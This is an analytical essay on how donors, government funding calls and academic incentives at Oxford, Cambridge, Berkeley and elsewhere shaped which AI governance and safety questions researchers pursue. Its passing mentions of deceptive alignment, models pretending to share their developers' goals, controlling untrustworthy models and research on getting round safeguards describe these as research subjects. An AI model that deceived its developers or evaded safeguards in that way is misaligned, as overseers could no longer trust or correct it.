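In March 2025 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of £4,251,555 over four years to Oxford. According to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025), the money was for a new programme in technical AI governance at the university's AI Governance Initiative, with support for students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has provided most of Open Philanthropy's money. The grant comes to a little over £1 million a year, whereas the Oxford Martin School's 2026 call for proposals, *Opportunities for research funding*, offers each new programme at most £1 million in total over two to five years.

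Work on the subject began before the grant. The initiative opened in September 2023, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* appeared as a preprint in July 2024, eight months before the grant. Robert Trager, the initiative's co-director, was one of the paper's 33 authors. Open Philanthropy named the subject, but used a term that the paper had already defined. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues had written the paper partly for research funders, so they may have influenced the donor more than it influenced them.

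Earlier grants weaken this conclusion. Ben Bucknall worked on the paper while at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and five other authors gave GovAI as an affiliation. Open Philanthropy had recommended $3 million for GovAI in May 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)* (2023), and had also supported it in 2021. Trager is GovAI's international governance lead, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Robert Trager*. Before they wrote the agenda, the donor had therefore helped to fund an organisation where several of the authors worked. But the 2023 grant was for general support, so GovAI could choose how to use it.

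The Oxford Martin School probably paid for most of the first 18 months of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It launched the initiative as one of its own programmes and named no outside donor. That autumn it advertised a three-year post (*Programme Manager, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative*). In a 2023 call for new programmes, the School offered between £100,000 and £1 million for one to five years and expected to pay for about a fifth of the lead director's time (Oxford Martin School, 2023).

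Other donors seem to have contributed little in that period. Open Philanthropy recommended $35,000 for research at the initiative through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university researchers. That was less than a year's pay for one postdoctoral researcher. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, listed no grant to the initiative in its rounds of late 2023 and 2024.

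If the Oxford Martin School did pay, the initiative chose frontier governance before it had a large outside donor for the subject. However, researchers can choose a subject because they expect somebody to fund it. The School asks applicants how their work will continue after its money runs out, and the programme manager's duties included looking for new sources of funds. The School describes this on its website as its usual method, and estimates that its programmes attracted over £100 million from elsewhere in its first 15 years. Anyone planning an AI programme in 2023 would have known that Open Philanthropy had supported AI governance for years. There is no direct evidence that this affected Oxford's choice, but the dates do not rule it out.

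Researchers elsewhere worked on the same problems, since the agenda had authors from Stanford, MIT, Cambridge, Berkeley and more than a dozen other organisations. But in 2025 Tallinn supported at least five of the organisations with authors on the paper, including GovAI, Palisade Research and the Oxford initiative itself, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), so they are not a comparison group of centres without this kind of funding.

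The grant most clearly affected how many people worked on the agenda. Seven doctoral students joined in autumn 2025, about six months after the award. TSG Lab's *Vacancies*, a page from an Oxford research group, calls the programme "one of the few routes" to full funding in this area at the university and encourages the group's own applicants to try it. Without the grant, Oxford would probably still have had an agenda for technical AI governance, but far fewer people to work on it.

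Open Philanthropy also funded a narrower project at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Open Philanthropy's *University of Oxford — AI Cybersecurity Project* records a grant of $264,666 over two years for "securing advanced AI systems against cyber theft". The Blavatnik School says that the team will study how governments and frontier companies could adopt common standards of protection. One of the project's leaders, Ciaran Martin, was the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He was already interested in cyber defence, but the grant may have led him to extend that interest to AI systems.

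### What other donors bought at Oxford

Donors with different concerns have paid for different AI research at the same university. The Dieter Schwarz Foundation, set up by the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, made one of the largest gifts in the Oxford Internet Institute's history. The University of Oxford's *Dieter Schwarz Foundation and Oxford announce major research collaboration* (2021) lists two research programmes, one on AI and work and the other on AI, government and policy. Each is led by an associate professor whose title includes the donor's name and the subject.

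The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, chose different problems, supporting experimental grants on how digital technologies affect "labour, institutions, and public scrutiny", according to TORCH's *Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance launched*. Stephen Schwarzman's foundation pays for a five-year fellowship programme at the Institute for Ethics in AI. The programme aims to contribute to regulation, industry practice and public awareness, according to the institute's *Revolutionising AI Ethics*.

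None of these donors made catastrophic risk the stated subject of its programme, which is consistent with the idea that Oxford's researchers study what donors will pay for. But the money also went to different kinds of scholars. The Internet Institute employs social scientists and the ethics institute employs philosophers, and neither group would be an obvious choice to verify how a cluster of chips has been used. We therefore cannot use this comparison to separate the influence of the donors' preferences from that of the departments' own.

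### Cambridge and Berkeley

The Leverhulme Trust gave the most money but had the least say in the subject of its grant. It awarded £10 million over ten years to Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence through an open call for "bold, disruptive thinking". Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), who already cared about AI, developed the proposal and chose both its subject and the new centre's broad remit. The grant created about ten postdoctoral posts across the partner universities.

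The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) describes $1 million in support for CSER, which allowed the centre to offer its next director a full five-year post. Matthew Connelly, a historian, took the post in July 2023. CSER had already studied existential risk for a decade, so the donor did not introduce the subject. It also did not restrict the centre to AI, and the work it listed with approval included papers on extreme climate change and volcanic eruptions.

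A smaller Cambridge grant is a particularly clear case of selection, because the donor supported a researcher the university had already hired and a subject he had already chosen. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund offered up to $200,000 for doctoral students and computing at the new laboratory of David Krueger, later a co-author of *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. The fund explained in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) that Krueger had already done "excellent safety work" and had recently joined the Cambridge faculty.

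Grants are more likely to have changed the questions at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), which moved from ethical principles to risk thresholds. Open Philanthropy recommended $300,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) for work on AI safety standards that might reduce risks from advanced AI, and a separate grant to CLTC for related work. Later grant pages mention support in July 2021, which appears to be this grant. Open Philanthropy added $210,000 for BERI in 2022, again with money for CLTC, and later $713,000 for risk management frameworks and the analysis of standards, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Risk Management Frameworks* (2024).

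The donor named the subject of the grants, which began years before Berkeley researchers published their recommendations on intolerable risk. This is stronger evidence of influence than there is for Oxford, but it is not proof. The researchers may have proposed the work themselves, and the US government was developing its own AI risk framework at the same time, which gave anyone interested in standards a good reason to get involved.

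CLTC's AI Policy Hub, which the Future of Life Institute supported from 2022, was aimed at younger researchers. CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub* reports 18 fellows in three yearly groups, all graduate students and from many disciplines, with 11 faculty advisers. The fellowship may have led a law student, for example, to take up AI policy, or she may have applied because she had already decided to work on it, and it is impossible to tell which without knowing her earlier plans.

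### Money from a donor who worries about extinction

A donor's beliefs can be a poor guide to the research he supports, and Tallinn is an example. He has supported work on existential risk since CSER's earliest days, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund asks panels of evaluators to divide the money rather than simply applying his priorities. In 2024 it added a panel for fairness and another for freedom to its main one. It also calculates what an evaluator with the average preferences of the whole group would recommend.

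The 2024 figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and the 2025 figures come from the fund's later announcement. The fund rounds its figures, so they do not always add up exactly.

| Recipient | Year | Main panel | Freedom panel | Fairness panel | Average evaluator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI: Futures and Responsibility, Cambridge | 2024 | $0 | $0 | $233,000 | $47,000 | $280,000 |
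| AI Governance Initiative, Oxford | 2025 | $0 | $12,000 | $154,000 | $144,000 | $311,000 |
| CLTC, Berkeley, through BERI | 2025 | $0 | $0 | $141,000 | $0 | $141,000 |

The main panel recommended no funding for any of the three. Most of the money came through the evaluators for fairness. In 2025 they included Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár, who studied the divide between AI safety and ethics. All three grants were for general support, so the donor did not name a subject.

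The evaluators and the recipients belong to the same small field. Irene Solaiman, the third member of the fairness panel in 2025, co-authored the technical governance agenda with Trager. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose Cambridge programme received a grant in 2024, sat on the main panel a year later. This need not involve favouritism, but it means that a researcher whose questions interest nobody in the field has little chance of a grant, even with several panels.

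Tallinn's fund also makes much more directive grants. Its committee for new initiatives approaches people itself, sometimes with "specific project ideas that we propose", according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*. In 2024 it gave a company $500,000 to prototype chips with built-in controls, a subject close to the proposals in Cambridge's report on computing power. The larger university gifts that year, including $4 million for Mila in Montreal and $400,000 for the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's work at Stanford, gave recipients more choice. The committee also gave $75,000 to FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability whose participants include some of the sharpest critics of research on existential risk.

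### How a donor's priorities reach daily work

Donors influence the choice of questions mostly through the topics they advertise, the posts they fund and when their grants end. Few direct researchers' day-to-day work.

Open Philanthropy was unusually open about its preferences in its *Request for Proposals* (2025), which offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical safety research in 21 areas. It starred eight favourites, including experiments on whether models pretend to share their developers' goals. It marked three areas with a dagger to show that proposals there would face a high bar and that undecided applicants should avoid them. Staff warned that they might ask applicants to connect their proposals to the organisation's reasons for concern.

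An assistant professor who works on the transparency of neural networks might have two good ideas: designing a new kind of model that is easier to understand, which is marked with a dagger, and using existing transparency methods to detect bad behaviour, which is marked with a star. She could apply for money to start her laboratory, beginning with a 300-word summary. It would be unwise to lead with the daggered idea unless she thought it was much better. If she won the grant for the starred project, she would hire students to work on it, and they would write their theses on it.

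Open Philanthropy meant the call to attract newcomers. It invited people who had "barely thought about" the topics and reported that many researchers had moved into safety in recent years. This is the best evidence from a donor's own pages that grants can change which questions researchers study, but it is not conclusive, because some of them may have wanted to move anyway and used the grant to do it. The staff also admitted that their list favoured areas their evaluators knew well and was not a ranking of the most important problems.

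A low ranking did not always exclude a subject from funding. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals marked conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI with a dagger and discouraged most applicants from proposing it. Yet CoRe Safe AI, a Carnegie Mellon centre devoted to this research, thanks Coefficient Giving for funding, though the grant may have been made outside the call. The centre's *Conceptual Research on Safe AI* argues that researchers who study only today's systems could miss problems that have not appeared yet.

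The leader of a new laboratory may already have settled research interests. Noam Kolt runs the Governance of AI Lab at the Hebrew University, which studies subjects including AI agents and the legal alignment of AI systems. During his doctorate he advised Google DeepMind and tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, according to MINT Lab's *Noam Kolt*. A donor to his laboratory is therefore supporting an existing line of work.

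The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *How to Apply?* encourages doctoral applicants to read two papers "to gain a sense of the priorities" of the programme. One is the 2024 agenda. The other is about machine unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model). Its lead author, Fazl Barez, heads the programme's technical work. Oxford's researchers wrote or helped write these priorities, but the donor's money gives applicants a reason to follow them.

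Applicants on the main route still propose their own projects, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Studentship Structure*. A studentship offered jointly with another Oxford doctoral centre left less choice, because AIMS CDT's *Fully funded 4 year doctoral studentship* set the project's title in advance, "Advancing Technical AI Governance and Safety". The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) also advertised the programme to its own members. A mathematician who could have spent her doctorate on protecting medical records might instead use the same cryptography to verify how a company trained its model. The grant would then have changed her questions, but no publication record would show it, because she had not yet published anything.

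Renewal dates matter because a grant can end before the students it funds have finished. If Oxford's four years run from the date of the award, the money ends in March 2029, but a student who began a four-year studentship in October 2025 will not finish until that autumn. The initiative therefore has to find more money before its first group has completed its theses, and its leaders will naturally want results that the present donor values, even if nobody asks them to. Leverhulme's ten-year grant gave researchers more time to follow a question that might not work out. When it was announced, Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that people could build lasting careers in the field.

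### Whether a few donors set the agenda

Critics argue that wealthy people who fear human extinction have used their money to set the field's questions. In a 2022 essay for *Wired*, Timnit Gebru blamed donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, for steering AI research towards speculative dangers. Frontier AI systems do more today than most people expected then, so the word "speculative" fits less well, but her argument about the donors' influence does not depend on whether the dangers are speculative.

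The donors' own accounts support part of the criticism. One aim listed in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* is to find and support capable people with "a passion for" making advanced AI turn out well over the long term. The organisation deliberately selected for such people through scholarships, career advice and organisations such as GovAI. After several years, a government looking for experts on AI governance would find many who shared the donor's concerns, partly because they had been able to stay in the field.

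Coefficient Giving's technical safety team alone made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, and it sometimes helps to found new organisations. Coefficient Giving's call for governance research favours six subjects, starting with technical AI governance, according to Granted AI, a directory of grants.

Other foundations have funded different questions. In November 2023, a coalition led by the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations promised at least $200 million for AI projects on equity, democracy and human rights, according to Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*. Ford mostly gives its AI grantees general support over several years, according to Devex. This leaves them freer to choose their subjects than project grants would. In October 2025, another coalition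 of ten foundations, Humanity AI, announced $500 million over five years for subjects including democracy, education and work. That averages $100 million a year, less than Coefficient Giving's technical safety team spent in 2025.

Schmidt Sciences, the organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, is harder to place on either side because it funds research on the safety of AI systems and on AI's benefits to science and society. Coefficient Giving does not fit neatly on one side either, because it funded MIT's risk repository, which covers far more than catastrophic risk.

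The donors' defenders reply that the grants paid for work nobody else would support. Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* describes the organisation as supporting often neglected causes, and the field's early history supports this. Sandberg recalled that academic funders preferred subjects with a track record, and CSER failed to win its European grant. GovAI needed $177,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund to start again outside Oxford in 2021, according to EA Funds' *July 2021* (2021). Without these donors, universities would probably have had fewer people ready to advise governments in 2023, and it is not clear that the money would have gone to research on bias instead.

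The reply was stronger in 2015 than it is now. By 2025 safety papers outnumbered ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's sample, so technical safety as a whole is no longer neglected. Some parts of it still are, including biological risk and the control of untrustworthy models, which were the main subject of hardly any papers in the sample. A donor who wants to fund neglected work would have a better case for those subjects than for another interpretability laboratory.

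## How government grants and commissions affected the choice of questions

A philanthropist can offer money to one researcher whose work she likes, as the Long-Term Future Fund did with David Krueger at Cambridge. Governments usually hold a competition. Officials publish a call listing the themes and eligibility rules, and outside academics review the proposals. A competition gives researchers without connections a better chance, but their questions still have to fit the themes, and a new minister or agency director may drop a theme before they have finished.

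The rules of a British competition in 2024 were typical. *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), from the national research funder UKRI and the AI Safety Institute, required each project to have a leader employed by an eligible British organisation and limited foreign partners to 30% of the money. UKRI ran the reviews and could choose part of the shortlist by lottery, which would limit the influence of the reviewers' tastes. But the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), made the final choice.

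### Britain's systemic safety grants

In May 2024 the British government promised up to £8.5 million for a research programme on *systemic AI safety*, which means protecting society and its infrastructure from the effects of AI rather than making the models safer. The government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* gives the example of limiting fake images by changing the platforms that spread them instead of the models that make them. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* adds critical infrastructure, the labour market and AI agents as possible subjects.

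More than 300 teams applied for the AI Security Institute's Systemic Safety Grants. According to the institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, over 150 reviewers cut the list to 82, and the institute chose 20 projects for grants of up to £200,000. Universities led 17 of them. The Alan Turing Institute, the Health and Safety Executive's research centre, and a health technology company led the other three. The winners included projects on AI in judges' decisions, training for union members, and cameras and microphones in wearable devices.

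The programme left out much frontier research. It covered risks over the next two to five years, and no funded project's title mentions biological weapons or checks on how companies train their models. The 20 grants totalled at most £4 million, less than half the sum announced, because the government planned a second phase based on the results of the first.

A funding call can also influence teams that don't win. For every winning team, about 14 others had written proposals to suit the call's themes, and some may have pursued their ideas with other funding.

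Academics also influenced the call. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, joined the institute on secondment to lead the programme. His secondment makes it harder to tell how far the call reflected the government's priorities rather than those of a university researcher.

### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute's next large programme was on *alignment*, which is research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. In its call, the institute asked how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", and invited researchers who had never considered the subject. The call was limited to risks from misaligned systems, so a study of criminals misusing a model that follows their instructions would have fallen outside it.

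The UK's AI alignment project opened in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. That was more than Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight the year before, which Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates at about $12 million. The fund later grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

Applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 proposals, and 60 won funding. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* does not say how many of the 60 were at universities, but two of the three projects it describes are university projects. In one, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying *mechanism design*, the study of rules that give people good reasons to behave as the designer wants. For example, an auction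 can be designed so that bidders do best by bidding what they think an item is worth. Bergemann and Morris want to find similar rules for AI systems, which differ from human bidders in that a designer can erase their memories.

In the other project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method that Silverstein helped develop. They hope that making the outcome of training more predictable will also make it easier to steer. Both teams applied existing methods to a question set in the call, and neither had to give up research on bias or employment to do so.

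Public money was less dependable than the launch suggested. When the AI Security Institute announced the winners in February 2026, it said that applications for another round would open that summer. It later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Safeguarded AI and the power grid

The largest of the three British programmes is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up to fund ambitious research. It began with the idea that mathematicians could prove an AI system safe for a particular job. Researchers would write a *world model*, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, and a specification of what counts as safe. The AI would then have to supply a proof, which a simple program could check, that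 its actions met the specification.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects on the underlying theory, 16 led by universities, including Oxford, Edinburgh and University College London. Most of the subjects come from logic, probability and category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. ARIA also offered £3.4 million to social scientists and lawyers to study how society could govern the technology. But Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* shows that ARIA excluded research on the technology's social impacts, reserving it for a later call.

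A funding call can affect a research question, as it did in a project on Britain's electricity grid. ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for applications of AI to *cyber-physical systems*, in which software controls physical equipment, and wanted "quantitative guarantees" of safety. One of its examples was optimising energy networks. Nine teams won funding, including one led by Thomas Morstyn, who runs a power systems laboratory at Oxford. His project, SAGEflex, is about AI agents that coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries.

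Suppose 100 homes share a transformer that can carry 500 kilowatts. If every home's agent learns to charge a car at 7 kilowatts as soon as the price falls, the load jumps to 700 kilowatts and the transformer may fail, even though each agent made a sensible choice for its owner. A quantitative guarantee might be a proof that the chance of an overload on any night is below one in a million if the model of the street is accurate.

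Morstyn already studied the grid, and ARIA's call added the demand for guarantees. But the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* quotes him as saying that his team had identified the lack of rigorous safeguards as the main obstacle to industry's use of such agents. He may therefore have wanted to work on guarantees anyway. The call made the work possible and probably affected its form, including the team's plans for formal safety specifications and a set of test problems.

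ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the AI itself, and had paid competing teams to spend three and a half months writing proposals. Programme director David Dalrymple then cancelled the competition shortly before it closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the abilities he had meant to fund.

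ARIA also cancelled the second phase of the applications programme, for which it had planned £8.4 million. It shifted its focus to cybersecurity and in 2026 invited teams to verify security-critical software or try to break it. Morstyn's project could finish, and ARIA considered extensions for a few exceptional teams. But a grid researcher who wanted new money from the programme would now have to present her work as security research or find a partner who worked on security.

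### American calls and cuts

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) published its call for research on *safe learning-enabled systems* in February 2023, before the release of GPT-4 and eight months before the Bletchley summit. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were partners in the programme, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for it. NSF barred employees of both organisations from taking part in proposals.

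Reviewers chose more practical projects than one might expect from a programme with a donor worried about advanced AI. In the first round, NSF announced 11 awards worth $10.9 million, all to university teams. At least five concerned vehicles, robots, power grids or other autonomous systems. Only two were about generative AI: a Harvard project on its safety in the "near and long term" and a project by UCLA and the University of Illinois on enforcing limits on what models produce.

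In June 2026 NSF and DARPA, the defence department's research agency, announced a very different programme called AI Forge. DARPA took the programme's three themes directly from the AI Action Plan, in which the White House had asked for research on interpretability, control and resistance to attack (DARPA, 2026). The project funding details in the table come from *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026).

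| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023 | AI Forge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | DARPA and NSF, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Purpose | Rigorous evidence that systems behave safely in unfamiliar conditions | AI breakthroughs for national security |
| Defence against attackers | Out of scope | One of three themes |
| Project funding | Up to $1.5 million over as long as four years | About $750,000 to $3 million over as long as one year |

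NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) excluded research on securing systems against adversaries as "not in scope", but three years later NSF was asking for it. AI Forge has had little time to affect research. In August 2026 it listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

Between the two calls, the federal government cut much of its funding for university research. In April 2025 it froze about $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard after the university refused its demands on admissions, hiring and governance. A federal judge ruled the cuts unlawful that September. In summer 2025 the government also suspended hundreds of millions of dollars in grants to UCLA, and a judge soon ordered it to restore those from NSF. Harvard and UCLA had led the two NSF safety projects on generative AI, but the cuts to the universities do not show that either project lost money or changed direction.

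Few sources document how these freezes affected AI governance research. The freezes applied to universities rather than subjects, and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center depends mainly on private gifts. A Harvard computer scientist with a federal grant was therefore more likely to lose funding than a fellow studying AI and the law at the centre. If the cuts affected which questions Harvard researchers chose, they may have done so mostly by making the researchers more dependent on donors.

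NSF's other cuts did depend on the subject. In April 2025 it began ending grants that no longer matched its priorities, and named misinformation and diversity among the affected subjects. It ended more than a thousand grants. A researcher studying how chatbots spread political falsehoods had good reason to look for another funder or describe the work differently.

### Canada's call for social scientists

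Canada's government took a broader approach. It gave C$27 million to the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that the programme's directors planned to start with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility of human extinction. They excluded AI's effects on the environment, partly to save money for safety.

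The first ten projects each received C$100,000. CIFAR then gave C$700,000 to each of two research networks, one on AI's bias against dialects and the other on protecting courts from fake evidence, according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*.

In October 2025 CIFAR opened a competition for researchers in the social sciences and humanities. *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) offered up to C$70,000 a year for two years. Computer scientists could take part, but the main applicant had to be an expert in a subject such as law, history or economics. Potential benefit to society counted for 35% of the score, more than twice as much as the applicants' research record.

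CIFAR had expected to fund up to six projects but chose eight. They include a plan for Indigenous communities to govern AI, a study of whether repeated conversations with a chatbot change voters' opinions, and an economic theory of how to certify AI for professional work. These projects address broad social questions, and a government AI safety institute funded all of them.

One winner also shows how researchers can borrow a funder's language. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at Toronto who had already worked on empathy, will study whether a chatbot's apparent sympathy makes patients trust it too much. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) calls this danger "deceptive alignment". In AI safety research, the term usually means that a model pretends to share its developers' goals while it pursues others, but a chatbot could mislead a patient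 with false warmth without having any hidden goal.

### New York's centre at Binghamton

In January 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced a centre for AI research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). The Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) lists $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and $25 million from SUNY for capital costs. According to Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, the donors' money was to pay for the centre's leaders, researchers and research, and the public money for its building and equipment. The donors were therefore funding the part of the centre that would choose its questions.

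On 10 November, Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research as a statewide network. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) reports that more than 80 scientists will take part from their own universities, using computing power from the state's Empire AI project. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia are the interim directors.

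The centre's main task is to test the safety and security of the most advanced models independently. At the state's request, it will also work with the office that registers developers under New York's RAISE Act. This arrangement is closer to a standing commission than a grant, and goes further than California's request for a single report on frontier policy. From January 2027, the Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Scientists who can read a company's framework and test its model could tell the state whether the model is consistent with the framework.

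New appointments are likely to make the centre's work more technical. The university's examples of Binghamton's existing AI research are studies of hate speech, cyberbullying and misleading headlines. The state's recruitment list includes the mathematical limits of AI, formal verification, hardware security, the behaviour of agents and biosecurity. The balance can change even if current researchers keep their topics, because most of the new scientists will have been hired to work on other subjects.

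### From "safety" to "security"

Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February, and ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Critics could reasonably conclude that governments were moving academics away from broad social questions and towards security and testing, and the funding figures partly support this. Britain's three programmes come to about £95 million, of which the systemic safety grants and ARIA's call for social scientists make up £12 million, or roughly an eighth. RAI UK (2026), which funds research on responsible AI, divided almost £200,000 among 11 projects on subjects such as skills and sustainability. This was only one small round of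 RAI UK's funding, but the average grant of about £18,000 would not pay a postdoctoral researcher for a year, and the smallest grant from the Alignment Project was £50,000.

These figures show which research governments funded, but not which questions academics gave up to do it. ARIA's money went largely to mathematicians and computer scientists, few of whom would otherwise have studied employment or discrimination. The agency also had a technical reason to turn to cybersecurity, because frontier models had become much better at hacking. The NSF's cancellation of grants is stronger evidence that a government pushed researchers away from social questions, but those grants covered far more than AI.

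Renaming Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute had less effect on its systemic safety grants than one might expect. The government presented the programme in May 2024 as a way to make society more resilient. That autumn's announcement was titled *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, and the 2025 awards page emphasised critical infrastructure. Misinformation, work and public services remained among the subjects throughout. This is weak evidence, because the institute had planned to notify the winners by the end of January, two weeks before the name change, and so may already have chosen them.

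Some researchers seem to have kept their questions and changed little except how they described them. Of the 22 titles on ARIA's list of theory projects, 14 do not mention AI, machine learning or neural networks. One of these is "Syntax and Semantics for Multimodal Petri Nets", about a type of diagram that computer scientists have used since the 1960s. Other titles attach the programme's name to an established subject, as in "Profunctors: A unified semantics for safeguarded AI". Profunctors are a standard tool of category theory that mathematicians had studied for decades before anyone considered using them for AI safety.

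Dave Parker of Oxford is a clearer case. He helped create PRISM, a program that calculates how likely a system with random behaviour is to fail. More than 20 years later, he and Nobuko Yoshida won ARIA funding to apply it to AI that manages business processes. Parker is now studying new systems, but he is still asking how to prove that a machine will probably do what it should.

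## How tenure, journals and disciplines affected the choice of questions

Computer scientists have long had conferences and journals for work on proving that systems behave correctly, so a hiring committee knows how to judge someone in that field, such as Dave Parker. A young political scientist who studies whether two governments could check each other's compliance with a limit on AI training is in a harder position, because her question is about both treaties and chips. Her colleagues may think it important but not know how to judge her answer.

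### From the hiring committee to the research question

A politics department filling a permanent post may receive hundreds of applications. The hiring committee cannot read everything, and most members work on other subjects, so they pay close attention to where each applicant has published. An adjunct lecturer, commenting on Daily Nous' *Philosophy’s Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025), blamed philosophers for creating "false scarcity" by relying on an imagined ranking of journals for hiring, promotion and tenure.

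Journal editors send promising manuscripts to specialists, who assess whether the method is sound and what the paper adds to earlier work. A paper on voting in Congress can draw on decades of research and thousands of recorded votes, while a paper on an AI treaty that nobody has signed has no such data and few qualified referees. Editors can therefore reject the treaty paper even if they take its subject seriously.

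A researcher who can get a paper on Congress accepted at the first or second attempt, but expects an AI paper to take four, will probably write about Congress until she has tenure. Academics in general behave roughly this way. They typically publish at an increasing rate until just before tenure, then take on newer and riskier subjects but write fewer highly cited papers.

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* that researchers' work has less impact the further they move from what they did before, whatever their field or career stage. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) traces this penalty back to doctoral admissions, where applicants from other disciplines are at a disadvantage. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of that disadvantage. A philosophy graduate who wants to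 work on verifying AI training would therefore do well to get a recommendation from a computer scientist.

Institutes that cross disciplines can have similar trouble, and the Future of Humanity Institute fell out with the philosophy faculty that housed it.

### Four disciplines compared

Computer science, political science, law and philosophy all study frontier AI, but they differ in what they count as a publication and how long authors wait for a decision. The table's political science figures are for the *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS) and come from Berinsky and Reiter (2025), in *Mid-Year Report to the Executive Council of the Midwest Political Science Association*. The law figures come from Scholastica (2026), whose submission system serves 747 law reviews, and the philosophy figure comes from authors' reports to the American Philosophical Association (2024). For computer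 science, the table gives the 2025 timetable of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

| Discipline | What counts most | Wait for a first decision | Frontier questions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Conference papers | 18 weeks from the deadline | How to test models; how to get round safeguards |
| Political science | Journal articles and books | 29 days on average | Whether states would keep an international agreement |
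| US law | Long articles in law reviews | 19 days on average for an acceptance, 47 for a rejection | Who is liable for harm; what regulators may demand |
| Philosophy | Journal articles | 3.2 months on average | Which risks are acceptable; whether AI systems have rights |

The political science figure is misleadingly low. AJPS editors rejected 54% of manuscripts without sending them to referees, after four days on average. The rest must have waited about 58 days, and even that is too low because the mid-year figures exclude papers still under review. Comparative Politics' *Review Data* (2026) reports a similar average, 67 days, for papers sent to outside referees. The American Political Science Review (2024) reported a median of 89 days before its editors invited an author to revise, and revising and resubmitting can add months.

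A political scientist who wants to study AI agreements can make her work easier to publish by studying older agreements. She might test whether inspections made states more likely to keep promises about chemical weapons, for which there are records, and discuss AI in the conclusion. That research would be useful, but it would provide little evidence about whether an inspector can tell what a cluster of chips has been doing.

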